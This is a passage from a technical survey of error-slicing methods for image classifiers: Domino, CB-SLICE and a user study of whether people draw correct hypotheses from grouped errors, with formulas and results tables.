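The watermark ranks low in the first column because few photos have one. The second column corrects for this, and there the watermark ranks first, but only just ahead of banners and rocks, which nobody had planted. An analyst who didn't already suspect watermarks might not pick them out. The ranking is also hard to interpret because the researchers redrew the watermarks with an image generator but blurred the other segments. They also had to set the segmentation program to look for watermarks, since its standard list of names didn't include them.

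### Grouping errors and naming the groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method that starts from the classifier's errors and needs neither heat maps nor edits. It embeds each image with CLIP, or with a similar network for medical data, then divides the images into groups by their embeddings, true labels and predicted labels. To do so, it maximises

$$\sum_i \log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

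where z is an image's embedding, y is its true label, ŷ is the predicted label and S_j is group j. A larger γ makes the groups more uniform in the type of error and less uniform in content. Without the labels, the method would simply group images with similar CLIP embeddings, whether or not the classifier got them right.

Domino names a group of images by averaging their embeddings, subtracting the average embedding for the group's most common class, and choosing the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Suppose an embedding consists of three numbers, for "zebra", "drawing" and "grass". The average for all zebra pictures is (1, 0.1, 0.8), and the average for a group of misclassified ones is (1, 0.9, 0.1). The difference is (0, 0.8, −0.7), so Domino chooses "drawing", which has a dot product of 0.8. Without the subtraction, it would choose "zebra", which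 is true but doesn't distinguish the misclassified pictures from other zebra pictures.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known problem groups. They created these groups by making a subgroup rare, linking it to the class or giving some of its members wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the correct name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of problem, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%.

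For classifiers trained on photographs, embeddings from CLIP and from a network trained only on images both worked much better than the classifiers' own. A classifier that confuses drawn zebras with horses may place the zebras among its horses, which makes them hard to pick out as a group. But CLIP may also separate images by properties unrelated to the errors.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, therefore group errors by the classifier's own concepts. Their method works only on concept bottleneck models. It begins by finding concepts that could have caused the errors. If ĉ is the predicted probability of concept i, its score for an image is

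$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

where D measures how much the class probabilities change when the program sets the concept to 0 or 1. CB-SLICE keeps the concepts with the highest average scores for each class and clusters the misclassified images by their predictions for these concepts. During training, it also favours groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. It describes each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

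The table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on bottleneck models with known problem groups. The first two columns show what share of the ten most typical images in a found group belong to the known group, and the last two show the same share for all images in the found group.

| Images | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole group | CB-SLICE, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 72% | 78% | 17% | 70% |
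| Faces | 63% | 92% | 45% | 66% |
| Cats outdoors and dogs indoors | 70% | 82% | 51% | 76% |
| Pairs of digits | 44% | 95% | 20% | 90% |

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. First, it groups only misclassified images, where the known problem groups should be more common. Konforti and colleagues consider this a likely reason for its success. Second, the model's list of concepts included the properties that defined the problem groups, such as the background or hair colour, in every test. The method would have more difficulty with a cause that nobody had labelled.

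Its descriptions can still be more informative than a single phrase. In one group, the model had mistaken land birds for water birds. The background does not seem to explain these mistakes, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water. The description showed that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for the birds in this group, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Another group contained blond men without big noses, a combination that was rare in the data. The model had predicted every listed concept correctly for this group but still chose the wrong class. Collecting more photos of such men might help with this error, whereas the land bird error calls for better recognition of size. However, Konforti and colleagues checked the descriptions only by examining examples.

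### Whether the groups lead to correct conclusions

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can work out from such groups what a classifier gets wrong. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 photos. The groups came from Domino, from another method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of errors. For each group, the students described where they thought the model performed badly and marked the photos that fitted their description.

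The researchers then looked for new photos that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on these photos was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on photos of the same kind of object in general. They found enough photos to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
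|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers found matching photos by ranking candidates with CLIP and then checking them by hand. This may have favoured Domino, which also uses CLIP. Students saw only the photos, so the results don't show whether Domino's phrases would have helped.

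Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to correct hypotheses than other groups. Across the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, the number of photos that fitted a description had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Because these methods look for errors, they can group images by a feature that doesn't make errors more likely. Suppose a model misses 100 of 1,000 giraffes, including 20 of the 200 that are behind a fence. The error rate is 10% with or without a fence. But a method can put exactly those 20 missed giraffes into one group, and "giraffes behind fences" then looks like an excellent hypothesis because every photo in the group shows a fence and is an error. To discover the problem, someone has to look at the 180 fenced giraffes that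 the model detected.

The students also disagreed about what the photos had in common. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For one group, all three wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use such disagreement to produce several hypotheses and test them all.

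They also recommend tools that let people test a hypothesis immediately on new photos. Such tools usually return examples that support the hypothesis, so they carry the same risk of confirmation bias as the pathology search tool. Johnson and colleagues propose searching for counterexamples instead, such as fenced giraffes that the model detected. But a tool can find only what the test collection contains, a limit that *GH-ESD* (2025) also emphasises. If the collection has no drawings of zebras, no method will find a group of misclassified ones.
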